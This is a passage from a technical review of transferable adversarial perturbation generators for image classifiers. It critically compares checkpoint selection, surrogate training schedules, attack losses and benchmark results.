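Their explanation is based on how the perturbations look, with smooth patterns after one epoch and strong local detail by the tenth. The adversarially trained targets had learned from images perturbed using other, normally trained classifiers. A generator trained against a normal classifier would gradually come to produce similar perturbations, which these targets have already learned to resist. This is plausible, but the evidence is a few example images from different epochs.

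### What smoothing does

A more direct test is to remove the fine detail from a finished generator's output. Naseer and colleagues did this with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. They then clipped the result to the perturbation budget. The table gives fooling rates in percent at a budget of 16, again with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Target | Paintings | Paintings, smoothed | ImageNet | ImageNet, smoothed |
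|---|---|---|---|---|
| IncRes-v2, normal | 99.8 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 90.5 |
| ResNet-152, normal | 98.9 | 93.6 | 98.1 | 91.8 |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 69.3 | 85.2 | 55.4 | 78.6 |
| IncRes-v2, adversarially trained | 64.8 | 75.9 | 36.4 | 68.9 |

Smoothing cost between 2 and 7 points on the normally trained targets and gained between 11 and 33 on the others. (The paper's figures for a smoothed comics generator against adversarially trained targets match another attack's to the last digit, so they are probably a copying error.)

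The order of the two steps matters because filtering before clipping weakens fine patterns but leaves coarse ones filling the whole budget. The 3 × 3 pixel filter, with a standard deviation of 1, reduces stripes that alternate at every pixel to about 10% of their height, and stripes that repeat every eight pixels to about 84%. If both start at a height of 100, the fine stripes shrink to 10, below the budget of 16, while the coarse ones shrink to 84 and are then clipped to 16. Larger filters lowered success on both kinds of target because they make the coarse patterns too weak as well.

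This supports the idea that the adversarially trained targets specifically resist fine detail. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the generator outputs a whole perturbed image, so the filter also blurs the photograph, which can cause mistakes by itself. The benefit of smoothing also depends on the budget. In a test on 5,000 images, smoothing the paintings generator's output raised the errors it added on one adversarially trained Inception-v3 from 33.9 to 47.8 percentage points at a budget of 16, but only from 72.5 to 73.1 at 32.

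### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent results confirm that adversarially trained classifiers are harder for generators to fool, but they provide less evidence of how success changes over epochs. *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025) tested the original AdvGAN with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. At a perturbation size of 10.26, AdvGAN succeeded 76% of the time on average against four normally trained classifiers and 47% against three adversarially trained ones. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Naseer and colleagues' method raised an adversarially trained classifier's error rate by only about two percentage points more than a single gradient step on ResNet-50 did.

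*PAR-AdvGAN* reports that AdvGAN's average success on the normally trained classifiers rose from 41% to 70% when the perturbation size increased from 8.41 to 9.88. Because AdvGAN's limit on perturbation size is soft, a black-box curve that rises over epochs may mean only that the perturbations got bigger, as with the UAN.

*GENADA* trained generators on time series for up to 200 epochs and found that all attacks reached a plateau, typically within 10 to 100 epochs, depending on the dataset and architecture. The generators also worked against target architectures other than the surrogate's. These results are consistent with success rising and then levelling off, as one would expect against normally trained targets. *GENADA* did not test whether success against adversarially trained targets falls, so the evidence for that decline on images still comes mainly from the 2019 experiment.

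### Choosing a checkpoint without the target

For adversarially trained targets, Naseer and colleagues stopped training early and kept the generator that did best. Choosing it requires results from an adversarially trained classifier, but they don't say which classifier or images they used. If they tested on the target itself, the attack was no longer strictly black-box, because they had to query the target to test each checkpoint.

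Their results for the two kinds of target may also come from different checkpoints, one after ten epochs and the other earlier. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained has to choose a single checkpoint.

The way around this is to treat classifiers as one treats images, and split them into three groups:

1. The training group contains the surrogate, or several surrogates. Only these classifiers supply gradients to the generator.
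2. The validation group contains stand-ins for the unknown target. The attacker runs each checkpoint against them, on validation images, and uses the results to choose the epoch and settings such as the size of the smoothing filter.
3. The test group contains the classifiers whose results go in the paper. The researcher runs the chosen checkpoint against them once, on images that played no part in the first two steps.

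Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, used such a split to choose a surrogate checkpoint. At every epoch, they perturbed 1,000 validation images and scored them on nine validation classifiers for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet, then tested the best checkpoint on ten others. Most of the classifier families appear in both groups. For example, both ImageNet groups contain a ResNet-50, though with separately trained weights. The split therefore guards against tuning to particular classifiers, but it gives less evidence about targets from unfamiliar families.

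The validation group also needs both kinds of training. Suppose a generator has these success rates on validation classifiers:

| Epoch | Normally trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 60% |
| 5 | 85% | 50% |
| 10 | 92% | 40% |

If the attacker thinks the target is adversarially trained with probability p, the expected success at epoch 10 is 92(1 − p) + 40p. Epoch 10 is the best choice if p is below 41%, epoch 5 if p is between 41% and 60%, and epoch 2 if p is above 60%. An attacker who validated only on normally trained classifiers would always pick epoch 10.

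This conflict also occurs in attacks that don't use generators. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) studies an attack that searches separately for each image and samples gradients in a neighbourhood around it. Success against normally trained targets peaked when the neighbourhood size was twice the perturbation budget, while success against adversarially trained targets kept rising as the neighbourhood grew further. The paper uses twice the budget as a compromise.

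### The surrogate's own training time

So far, "epoch" has referred to the generator's training, during which the surrogate is frozen. How long the surrogate itself was trained beforehand also affects transfer. "Early stopping" can refer to either training run, so the two are easy to confuse.

Wang and Farnia's early-stopped surrogates, described in the previous section, are one example. Miller and Vosoughi (2020) studied the effect in more detail in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*. They trained each surrogate for 90 epochs, saved it after every epoch, and used the saved copies to attack other classifiers. The attack was an iterative search with momentum over each image's pixels, with a budget of 0.05 of the pixel range, or about 13 on the 0-255 scale. A "fully trained" surrogate is the copy with the lowest validation loss, which came between epochs 80 and 89.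 The table gives the target's error rate in percent.

| Data | Surrogate | Target | Fully trained | Best earlier copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | 84.1 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | 73.4 | 94.4 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-121 | GoogLeNet | 69.3 | 81.8 |
| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 | 70.4 | 68.5 |

Picking the best copy after seeing the results inflates its score slightly, but not by 21 points. For all but one attack, the same epoch was best against every target, so an attacker could find it with validation classifiers. Among the surrogates, only MobileNetV2 gained little or nothing on ImageNet. The effect also disappeared when both the surrogate and the target had adversarial training strong enough to resist iterative attacks.

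Gubri and colleagues found smaller gains with a smaller budget of 4/255 and a checkpoint chosen on separate validation classifiers. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, stopping early raised average success over ten targets from 56.1% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 17.8% to 20.0% on ImageNet. In an earlier version of the paper, which lists results for each ImageNet target, success against another ResNet-50 rose from 44.5% to 51.5%, but success against Swin-S, a vision transformer, fell from 3.3% to 2.7%.

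### The learning rate matters more than the number of epochs

The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and many schedules cut it to a tenth at fixed epochs. On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues cut it at epochs 50 and 100, and the best surrogate for each of the ten targets came between epochs 51 and 55. They then trained five more surrogates with a single cut at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. Transfer peaked just after each cut, though the peak was weaker for the cut at epoch 25, when the surrogate was still far from fully trained. With a constant learning rate, transfer levelled off without peaking.

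The name "undertrained" is slightly misleading. A surrogate whose learning rate was cut at epoch 125 transfers well at epoch 126, even though it has trained for longer than the standard surrogate has when it transfers best. The decline in transfer comes from continued training at a low learning rate.

Miller and Vosoughi found the same pattern in other settings. When they cut the learning rate at epochs 30 and 60, the best epoch for transfer fell between 30 and 35 or between 60 and 65 for every initial learning rate they tried. The effect persisted for batch sizes from 32 to 512 but was weaker with Adam. When the learning rate went up and down in cycles, transfer followed it. A rule such as "stop after a third of training" would therefore fail under another optimiser or schedule.

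### Competing explanations

Several earlier studies explained early stopping by distinguishing robust features, which still predict the class after a small perturbation, from non-robust features, which predict it only on clean images. On this account, classifiers learn mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later, so surrogates from early in training have more in common with other classifiers.

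Gubri and colleagues tested the feature account of surrogate training with versions of CIFAR-10 that contain mostly robust or mostly non-robust features. Transfer from surrogates trained on either version peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then declined. If the account were right, transfer should have risen during training on non-robust features and fallen during training on robust ones. When the researchers instead attacked targets trained on the altered data, the same surrogate epoch was best for both kinds of target. These results are strong evidence against the account. They don't contradict the opposite trends that Naseer and colleagues found, because those came from training a generator with a fixed surrogate.

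Gubri and colleagues prefer an explanation based on sharpness, meaning how steeply a classifier's training loss rises when its weights change a little. They measured it from the second derivatives of the loss. Sharpness dropped abruptly after each cut in the learning rate, just as transfer peaked, then slowly rose while transfer declined. They also trained surrogates with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which computes each gradient at a nearby, worse setting of the weights:

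w ← w − α(∇L(w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖) + λw)

Here L is the training loss, α the learning rate, λ the weight decay and ρ the distance to the nearby point. With an unusually large ρ, fully trained surrogates reached 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 48.8% on ImageNet, far above the early-stopped ones, but needed twice the computation. Long training is evidently not harmful in itself. But SAM changes more than sharpness, so its success doesn't prove that sharpness is the cause.

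Sharpness can rise when the learning rate falls. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) measured how much language models' predictions changed when random noise was added to their weights. In two models with a long phase of constant learning rate, this measure stayed flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose dramatically. One reason to expect a rise is that a lower learning rate lets training settle in sharper regions of the loss. On a simple quadratic loss with curvature h, each gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate, so training diverges if h exceeds 2/η. Cutting η from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that limit from 20 to 200. This could explain the slow rise in sharpness in Gubri and colleagues' surrogates, but not the sudden drop before it.

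Miller and Vosoughi looked at the loss as a function of the image instead of the weights. In their account, a good surrogate has gradients that point in similar directions to the target's. Its loss also has little curvature around each image, so the attack is less likely to get stuck at a peak that exists only on the surrogate. Curvature reached a local minimum at the best epoch for every surrogate except MobileNetV2, which benefited least. Gradient similarity fits less well, because it often stayed high while transfer declined. A regression on both quantities explained 68% of the variation in accuracy after the attack. Its very small p-values deserve less weight, because neighbouring epochs of one training run are not independent.

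### The target's training counts too

The classifier transfer gap also depends on how the target was trained, even with the same architecture. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) trained ResNet-18 targets on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and attacked them from ten surrogates with default settings. At a budget of 8/255, the attack changed nearly all the labels predicted by a target trained with a learning rate of 0.1, but only about 52% with a learning rate of 0.0001. The lower learning rate also reduced the target's accuracy on clean images from 95% to 83%.

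Zimmer and Karame argue that training a target with a low learning rate makes its loss less smooth and its gradients less similar to the surrogates'. They support this with an upper bound on transfer, but in the bound as printed, a less smooth target raises the bound if nothing else changes. Their argument therefore holds only if the drop in gradient similarity outweighs that effect. The experimental result doesn't depend on the bound, and it suggests that a validation group should vary the training settings as well as the architecture.

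All of these surrogate experiments used attacks that search separately for each image. A generator might gain just as much from a surrogate saved right after a learning-rate cut, or it might gain less because its weights have to suit thousands of images at once. To find out, one could save a surrogate at several epochs, train a generator against each copy with the same images and number of updates, and score every generator checkpoint on the same validation classifiers. Comparing the scores would show whether the best time to stop training the generator depends on when the surrogate was saved.

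## Training objectives that make perturbations less specific to one classifier

A different loss can steer the generator towards different perturbations from the start of training, whereas choosing a checkpoint only selects among the generators that a run produces. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several losses to improve transfer, based on different explanations of why a generator fits its surrogate too closely. The generator may exploit details of the surrogate's output layer or disturb only a few of the surrogate's internal features. The surrogate may also have too little in common with other classifiers, or the generator's own features may be unstable.

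### Using the change in the surrogate's output

In place of ordinary cross-entropy, *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* uses a relativistic cross-entropy, which depends on how much the perturbation changes the surrogate's logits. Let a_k be the logit for class k on the clean image, a′_k the logit on the perturbed image, and y the class that the surrogate predicts for the clean image. The two losses, which the generator is trained to increase, are

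cross-entropy = −log( exp(a′_y) / Σₖ exp(a′_k) )

relativistic cross-entropy = −log( exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σₖ exp(a′_k − a_k) )

If a perturbation leaves all the logits unchanged, every difference is zero and the relativistic loss gives each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes a probability of 0.001. Its slope with respect to the logit of class y is then −0.999, however confident the surrogate is. The relativistic loss therefore reduces the same imbalance between images as GAP's outer logarithm does.

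Naseer and colleagues attribute the better results to larger gradients. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, because they trained with Adam, which largely cancels any scaling applied equally to all gradients. The relative weight given to each image can still matter, as can the choice of which wrong classes to raise. Suppose three classes have clean logits of 10, 5 and 0, and perturbed logits of 8, 5 and 4. Cross-entropy pushes the second class up more strongly than the third, with slopes of 0.047 and 0.017, because the second is more probable. The relativistic loss pushes the third up more strongly, with slopes of 0.018 for the second and 0.98 for the third, because the third class's logit has risen the most.

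The main ablation changes only the loss. The surrogate is ResNet-152, the training images are paintings, and the figures are fooling rates in percent on ImageNet validation images.

| Loss | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | SqueezeNet | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.21 | 78.96 | 69.32 | 66.45 |
| Relativistic | 86.95 | 85.88 | 77.81 | 75.21 |

The gains of 7 to 9 points are too large to be sampling error on 50,000 images. But the ablation doesn't include the fooling rate on ResNet-152 itself, so the relativistic loss may have made the attack stronger on every classifier without making it less specific to the surrogate.

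Naseer and colleagues also split ImageNet into two disjoint sets of 500 classes and trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 classifiers on these sets from scratch. Perturbations trained with the relativistic loss again transferred better to unseen classes. A surrogate and a target trained on different halves have no output classes in common, so the perturbation must disturb something they share below the output layer.

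### Disturbing features in the middle of the surrogate

Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), left the output layer out of the loss altogether. They argue that a classifier's last layers are specific to its architecture and task, while its middle layers respond to textures that many classifiers use. The first layers detect colours and edges, but disturbing them takes a larger perturbation. Their generator maximises

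‖f_l(x) − f_l(x̂)‖²

where f_l(x) contains the surrogate's activations at layer l for the clean image, and f_l(x̂) those for the perturbed one. The loss needs no labels.

The next table compares this loss with GAP and the relativistic loss at a perturbation budget of 10. All three methods use the same generator architecture. Each figure is a fooling rate in percent, averaged over the four classifiers in the table other than the surrogate.

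| Surrogate | ImageNet: GAP | ImageNet: relativistic | ImageNet: mid-level | Paintings: GAP | Paintings: relativistic | Paintings: mid-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 71.6 | 48.0 | 62.8 | 71.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 90.5 | 68.0 | 78.9 | 89.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 85.3 | 84.2 | 93.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.1 | 81.3 | 94.9 | 73.2 | 73.0 | 88.7 |
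| SqueezeNet | 62.6 | 66.3 | 83.0 | 58.2 | 57.7 | 81.7 |

With paintings and a ResNet-152 surrogate, the relativistic loss beat GAP by 11 points, which agrees with the earlier ablation. It also helped with VGG-16, but not with the other three surrogates. When Nakka and Salzmann used a surrogate trained on chest X-rays to attack ImageNet classifiers, the relativistic loss did worse than GAP, at 50.0% against 59.0%. This is evidence against Naseer and colleagues' view that the relativistic signal does not depend on the kind of image.

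The mid-level loss gave the best average in every row. With ImageNet training images, black-box success was 86.8% with the mid-level loss and 76.5% with the relativistic loss. White-box success averaged about 99.5% with both, so the classifier transfer gap narrowed. When the targets came from the same family as a ResNet-152 surrogate, the mid-level loss's advantage was only 1.7 points, as one would expect if the relativistic loss mostly overfits to architecture.

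In some individual results, however, the relativistic loss did better than the mid-level loss. With paintings as training images and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, generators trained with the relativistic loss fooled ResNet-152 on 96.4% of images, compared with 88.2% for the mid-level loss. Against a ResNet-50 trained to resist iterative attacks, at a perturbation budget of 16, the relativistic loss raised the error rate by 5.4 percentage points and the mid-level loss by 3.3.

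The mid-level loss also depends less on the training images. Nakka and Salzmann trained generators on chest X-rays to attack an ImageNet ResNet-152. With the relativistic loss, the perturbations fooled that classifier on 25.3% of ImageNet images, compared with 62.8% with the mid-level loss. This is a white-box test, so the difference reflects how well the attack transfers to new images, not to a new classifier.

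Perturbations trained against image classifiers also disrupted object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. At a perturbation budget of 16, generators trained on ImageNet lowered the average precision of four detectors from 62.7% to 14.4% with the relativistic loss and to 9.3% with the mid-level loss. Although the relativistic loss is computed from the output layer, it still produces perturbations that damage features other networks use.

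The mid-level loss uses a different layer and also replaces cross-entropy with a distance, so comparing it with the output-layer losses does not isolate the effect of the layer. Nakka and Salzmann chose the layer by trying about five blocks per surrogate, and found that the best one did not depend on the target. The output-layer losses had no similar setting to tune. Jeong and colleagues tested the layer's effect more directly by moving the same loss, based on cosine similarity, between VGG-16's five pooling layers. The third gave the strongest attacks on new classifiers, new datasets and other tasks.

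### One channel at a time

A perturbation can produce a large distance over a whole layer by disturbing only a small part of that layer. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) examined a generator trained with the mid-level loss on layer 18 of VGG-16. About 424 of the layer's 512 channels, which they call neurons, barely changed, and the most disturbed ones all responded to similar circular patterns. Squaring the distance favours this concentration, because shifting one channel by 10 adds 100 to the loss, while shifting ten channels by 1 each adds only 10.

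NAT (Neuron Attack for Transferability) keeps the surrogate, the layer and the squared distance, but computes the distance on a single channel j:

‖f_l^j(x) − f_l^j(x̂)‖²

Each channel gets its own generator. Fully training 512 generators would take too much compute, so Nakka and Alahi first trained each one for 15 minutes on about 3% of ImageNet. They then ranked the generators by their success against DenseNet-121 and trained the best 40 on all the images.

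The table gives average fooling rates on 41 ImageNet classifiers at a perturbation budget of 10, with VGG-16 as the surrogate for every method. The NAT column is for the top-ranked generator alone. BIA, a 2022 method, also attacks a middle layer but uses cosine similarity.

| Targets | GAP | Relativistic | BIA | Mid-level distance | NAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 59.2 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 71.5 | 84.0 |
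| 7 transformers | 16.0 | 17.9 | 18.9 | 15.5 | 25.0 |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 27.2 | 34.2 | 32.7 | 35.4 | 53.6 |

The ranking depends on the target architecture. The mid-level distance was the best of the four older methods on convolutional networks and the worst on transformers. Gaussian noise with the same budget changed 18% of ResNet-50's labels in the test described earlier, so training may contribute little to the rates of 16% to 19% on transformers.

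NAT has the highest average in each row, but the comparison doesn't show that attacking a single channel is the reason. NAT selected its generator from 512 candidates using a validation classifier, while each of the other methods had one generator per surrogate and at most a few layers to choose from. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the search, one could train many generators with the whole-layer distance and different random seeds, then select among them in the same way.

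Nakka and Alahi varied the classifier used for ranking. Ranking on VGG-16 itself lowered average success by no more than about two points in each group. But this test counted an attack as successful if any of the 40 generators fooled the target, which can hide a poor choice of the first generator. For the same reason, NAT's rates for several attempts, such as 93.9% on convolutional networks with ten generators, are not comparable with the single-attempt rates in the table. They also require an attacker who can query the target and see which attempts work.

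On classifiers for bird species, car models and aircraft types, NAT's top generator reduced average accuracy to 40.9%, compared with 50.1% for a generator trained with the mid-level distance. The mid-level distance generator was stronger, however, against the ResNet-50 classifiers for birds and aircraft. No channel was best in every case, though one generator had the highest fooling rate on 23 of the 41 ImageNet targets.

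### Changing what the surrogate has learned

The methods described so far use surrogates trained to predict labels. In *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue that training on labels discards image information that other classifiers may use. Their method, dSVA, attacks two vision transformers trained without labels, DINO and MAE. DINO learned to give similar representations to different views of the same image, and tends to capture overall shape. MAE learned to fill in hidden patches, and captures more local texture.

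A transformer layer computes three vectors for each image patch, called a query, a key and a value, and uses them to combine information across patches. dSVA takes DINO's keys and MAE's queries from the second-to-last layer. For each network, the loss is

cos( F(x) ⊙ γS, F(x̂) ⊙ γS )

where F contains the chosen vectors, S is a map of how much attention the network pays to each patch of the clean image, and ⊙ multiplies the two patch by patch. Training minimises the average of this loss over the two networks. Wu and colleagues set γ to 100, but its value should make no difference, because multiplying both vectors by the same number leaves their cosine similarity unchanged.

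They trained the generator for one epoch on ImageNet with a budget of 10 and tested it on 1,000 images. The next table gives average fooling rates over six convolutional networks and over six other networks, namely five transformers and an MLP-Mixer, which has neither convolutions nor attention. The three transformer surrogates are all ViT-B/16 models trained in different ways.

| Method | Surrogate | Convolutional targets | Other targets |
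|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | VGG-19 | 69.8 | 21.0 |
| Relativistic | DenseNet-169 | 85.9 | 42.8 |
| Relativistic | Transformer trained on labels | 84.7 | 66.5 |
| BIA | VGG-19 | 79.7 | 24.2 |
| BIA | Transformer trained on labels | 34.5 | 17.8 |
| dSVA | DINO | 78.8 | 51.4 |
| dSVA | MAE | 83.4 | 49.5 |
| dSVA | DINO and MAE | 91.7 | 67.3 |

With both surrogates, dSVA had the highest average in each column, but it led the relativistic loss with a label-trained transformer by less than one point on the non-convolutional targets. The relativistic loss did better on two of those targets, by 2 points on Swin-B and 9 points on PiT-B. With only one self-supervised surrogate, dSVA was weaker than the relativistic loss with the label-trained transformer in both columns.

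These results don't support the idea that self-supervision alone makes a surrogate better. Wu and colleagues found that dSVA's own loss worked better with either self-supervised network than with the label-trained one, so self-supervision helps with that loss. But much of the remaining advantage may come from attacking two different surrogates at once, since the pair beat the single-surrogate average by 13.7 points. Comparing the pair with two label-trained surrogates, or with one of each kind, would show how much self-supervision adds.

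dSVA has a clearer advantage against adversarially trained classifiers. On six of them, it averaged 73.3%, compared with 61.1% for the relativistic loss with the label-trained transformer. DINO alone reached 63.1% and MAE alone 46.3%, so MAE contributed much more as part of the pair than it achieved by itself.

The choice of layer also affects transfer in transformers. For both DINO and MAE, attack success tended to rise with depth up to the second-to-last layer and then fell at the last. This fits the idea that the final layer is too specific, but the best layer is much closer to the output than in VGG-16. Wu and colleagues chose the layer, the type of vector and the balance between DINO and MAE using results on the target models, so some of dSVA's lead may come from tuning to those targets.

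### Steadying the generator's own features

Jeong and colleagues changed the generator's training and left the surrogate's loss as it was. They noticed that the outline of the main object becomes less distinct as an image passes through the generator's six residual blocks. They argue that the generator loses information about the object and spreads the perturbation over the background, where it transfers less well.

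Their method adds a second generator, the teacher, whose weights θ′ are a moving average of the weights θ of the generator in training, the student. After each update,

θ′ ← 0.999 θ′ + 0.001 θ

so the teacher reflects roughly the last 1,000 updates. Another loss keeps the student's features g_l close to the teacher's features g′_l in the first two residual blocks:

Σₗ w_l · max(0, 0.6 − cos(g_l, g′_l))

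The method also learns the weights w_l, which add up to 1. The loss is zero once the cosine similarity exceeds 0.6 in both blocks. The total loss is the original attack loss plus 0.7 times this loss. A forward pass takes 27% longer in training, but the teacher becomes the final generator, which is no slower.

Jeong and colleagues added the method to six existing attacks, using VGG-16 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 10 and one epoch of training on ImageNet. To assess instability, they measured the overlap between the main object's position and the foreground region in each block's features. The table shows how much this overlap varied between blocks and how many points the method added to the attack success rate on correctly classified images, averaged over the black-box targets.

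| Attack | Variability before | Variability after | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | 2.77 | 1.51 | +8.55 |
| Mid-level distance | 2.59 | 2.98 | +8.47 |
| BIA | 2.82 | 2.06 | +1.47 |
| GAMA | 2.46 | 1.41 | +1.44 |
| FACL | 2.19 | 1.17 | +1.35 |
| PDCL | 2.08 | 0.71 | +0.09 |

GAMA and PDCL guide training with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and FACL works on the frequencies in an image. The results don't fit the proposed explanation, because variability fell most for PDCL, which gained almost nothing, and rose for the mid-level distance, which gained over eight points.

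The frequencies in the generator's features don't consistently explain the gains either. In the last blocks, the share of energy at low frequencies, which carry coarse shapes, rose from 0.77 to 0.96 for the relativistic loss and fell from 0.95 to 0.75 for the mid-level distance, though both attacks gained about the same amount.

The gains also depend on the target. With the relativistic loss, the method raised success by 7 to 42 points on each of the 11 convolutional targets, but changed it by −1.0 to +0.1 points on the other ten, which include transformers and Mamba networks. With the mid-level distance, success rose by 2 to 16 points on every target.

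Another ablation used BIA as the base attack. Success on new classifiers was 42.6% for BIA alone, 33.4% with the teacher but no consistency loss, and 44.0% with both. Without the consistency loss, the teacher has no effect on the student, so the only change is averaging the final generator's weights. Averaging therefore reduced success by 9.2 percentage points, although Jeong and colleagues describe gains from each component. On new datasets, averaging raised success from 45.0% to 47.6%, and adding the consistency loss raised it to 49.0%.

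Applying the consistency loss to the middle blocks, the late blocks or all six gave slightly less success on new classifiers than BIA alone. Applying it to the early blocks can evidently improve transfer, but the results don't show that it does so by keeping the object's outline stable.

### Generators under common settings

Comparisons across these papers are unreliable because they train differently, even though most use a perturbation budget of 10. Naseer et al. trained for ten epochs on paintings, while Wu et al. and Jeong et al. trained for one epoch on ImageNet. Nakka and Alahi used generators released by the original authors for three of their four baselines, so the amount of training may differ even within a single table.

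The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests seven generation-based attacks under the same conditions, with a perturbation budget of 16. It includes the relativistic loss, the mid-level distance and dSVA, but not NAT or the moving-average teacher. The table gives error rates in percent, which include images that the classifier misclassifies even without a perturbation. DiffPure is a defence that uses an image-generating model to remove perturbations before classification.

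| Method | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Swin | DiffPure | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | 97.1 | 95.9 | 38.3 | 44.6 | 68.7 | 32.5 | 69.6 |
| Mid-level distance | 99.6 | 98.8 | 53.5 | 69.7 | 94.1 | 26.0 | 75.1 |
| dSVA | 68.0 | 89.3 | 56.3 | 36.5 | 53.1 | 46.9 | 58.5 |

The other four methods averaged between 43% and 52%. On the seven undefended classifiers other than ResNet-50, the mid-level distance averaged 87.5% and the relativistic loss 76.7%. This 11-point advantage is close to the 10 points in Nakka and Salzmann's comparison, despite the different targets and budget. Most of the advantage comes from transformers, because both methods are near 100% on the convolutional networks.

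The average over all 13 is less useful for judging dSVA. ResNet-50 is the benchmark's default surrogate, but dSVA trains against DINO and MAE, so its result on ResNet-50 is a black-box one. The benchmark also reports much weaker results for dSVA than Wu and colleagues do. They fooled PiT-B on 50.5% of images at a budget of 10, but the benchmark's error rate on PiT is only 36.5% at a budget of 16, even though the larger budget and the inclusion of clean errors should both have raised it. Different model versions or implementations may explain the gap, but dSVA's place in the ranking is uncertain until this is resolved.

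### Which explanations hold up

In Wu and colleagues' results, changing the surrogate helped more than changing the loss. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, replacing the relativistic loss with BIA's mid-level loss added 10 points on convolutional targets and 3 on the others. Keeping the relativistic loss but replacing VGG-19 with a label-trained transformer added 15 and 45 points, respectively. A narrow choice of surrogate therefore seems to be the main reason these generators fail against transformers.

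Fitting the surrogate's output layer is a good explanation for part of the transfer gap between convolutional networks, where mid-level losses usually transfer better. It doesn't hold in general, because with the label-trained transformer as surrogate, the relativistic loss beat BIA by about 50 points on both groups of targets. A better choice of features might reduce that difference, since BIA's loss was designed for convolutional layers, and Wu and colleagues found that attacking a layer's whole output transferred worse than attacking its queries or keys.

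The evidence that the choice of layer matters is stronger than the evidence that middle layers are always best. Attackers therefore need validation classifiers to choose the layer as well as the checkpoint. NAT's results suggest that spreading the attack over different channels could help further, but its search over 512 generators could also explain them. The idea that instability in the generator's features limits transfer has the least support, because transfer improved even when instability did not decrease and barely improved when instability decreased most.

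It is still unclear why perturbations trained against some surrogates transfer to more kinds of classifier than others. DenseNet-169 and VGG-19 are both convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labels, yet switching from VGG-19 to DenseNet-169 raised the relativistic loss's success rate on non-convolutional targets from 21.0% to 42.8%.

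## Convergence and stalling when the attacked classifier is fixed

When only the generator learns, training has converged once it reaches a near-stationary point, where the gradient of the average loss J(φ) with respect to the generator's weights φ is close to zero. Small changes to the weights would barely change the loss there. The attack may still be weak, because the gradient is also close to zero at poor local minima, at saddle points and on plateaus where the perturbation fools the classifier on almost no inputs.

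*GENADA* includes a theorem that seems to promise more. In it, J is a loss that the generator tries to raise, and J* is its highest attainable value. The theorem bounds how far the generator's average loss falls short of the loss from the best perturbation for each input:

shortfall ≤ (L/2) · η² + ‖∇J(φ)‖² / (2μ)

L is an upper bound on how fast the gradient of the classifier's loss changes with the perturbation. η is the largest distance between the best perturbation for an input and the one an ideally trained generator would output. μ is the constant in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires ½‖∇J(φ)‖² ≥ μ(J* − J(φ)) for all weights φ.

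This condition rules out stalling by assumption, because it allows a zero gradient only where J is at its maximum. The result also depends heavily on μ. With a gradient norm of 0.01, the second term is 0.0005 if μ is 0.1, but 5 if μ is 0.00001.

The proof of the first term mistakenly leaves out the slope of the loss multiplied by η, which matters whenever the best perturbation lies at the edge of the budget. Suppose the loss equals the perturbation δ and the budget is 1. The best perturbation is 1, so a generator that outputs 0.9 falls short by 0.1. But the slope never changes, so L is zero and the theorem gives a shortfall of zero.

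### Four reasons for a flat success curve

A success curve may flatten because the generator has found a good solution, but there are at least three other possible reasons. The loss may provide almost no gradient on the images on which the attack still fails. The outputs may have saturated, meaning they are at the edge of the perturbation budget, where the function that limits them is flat. Or the learning rate may have become so small that the weights barely change. Measuring the gradient at both the perturbed image's pixels and the generator's weights helps to tell these cases apart.

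| Cause | Gradient at the pixels of resisting images | Gradient at the generator's weights | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good solution | Often large | Large for single images, but cancels in the average | New random seeds, which should do no better |
| Loss too flat | Close to zero | Close to zero for those images | A loss based on logits |
| Outputs saturated | Often large | Close to zero even for single images | Checking whether pixels sit at the wrong edge |
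| Learning rate too low | Any size | Clearly above zero on average | Raising the rate from a saved checkpoint |

Stalling can have several causes at once. Saturation can also be the normal result of successful training, as with the L-infinity generator of Poursaeed and colleagues. It is harmful only if some pixels are stuck at +ε when −ε would work better, or the reverse.

### Losses that flatten

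The fooling term in the UAN loss stops providing gradient for an image once another class leads the original by a threshold κ in log-probability. Hayes and Danezis set κ to zero in all their experiments, so an image stops contributing to this term as soon as it fools the classifier. This leaves more of the gradient for images that do not yet fool it. But if a whole batch already fools the classifier, the only gradient left comes from the norm penalty, which favours smaller perturbations. Images with narrow margins could then return to their original class and start contributing again, keeping the success rate slightly below its peak. A positive κ would leave a safety margin.

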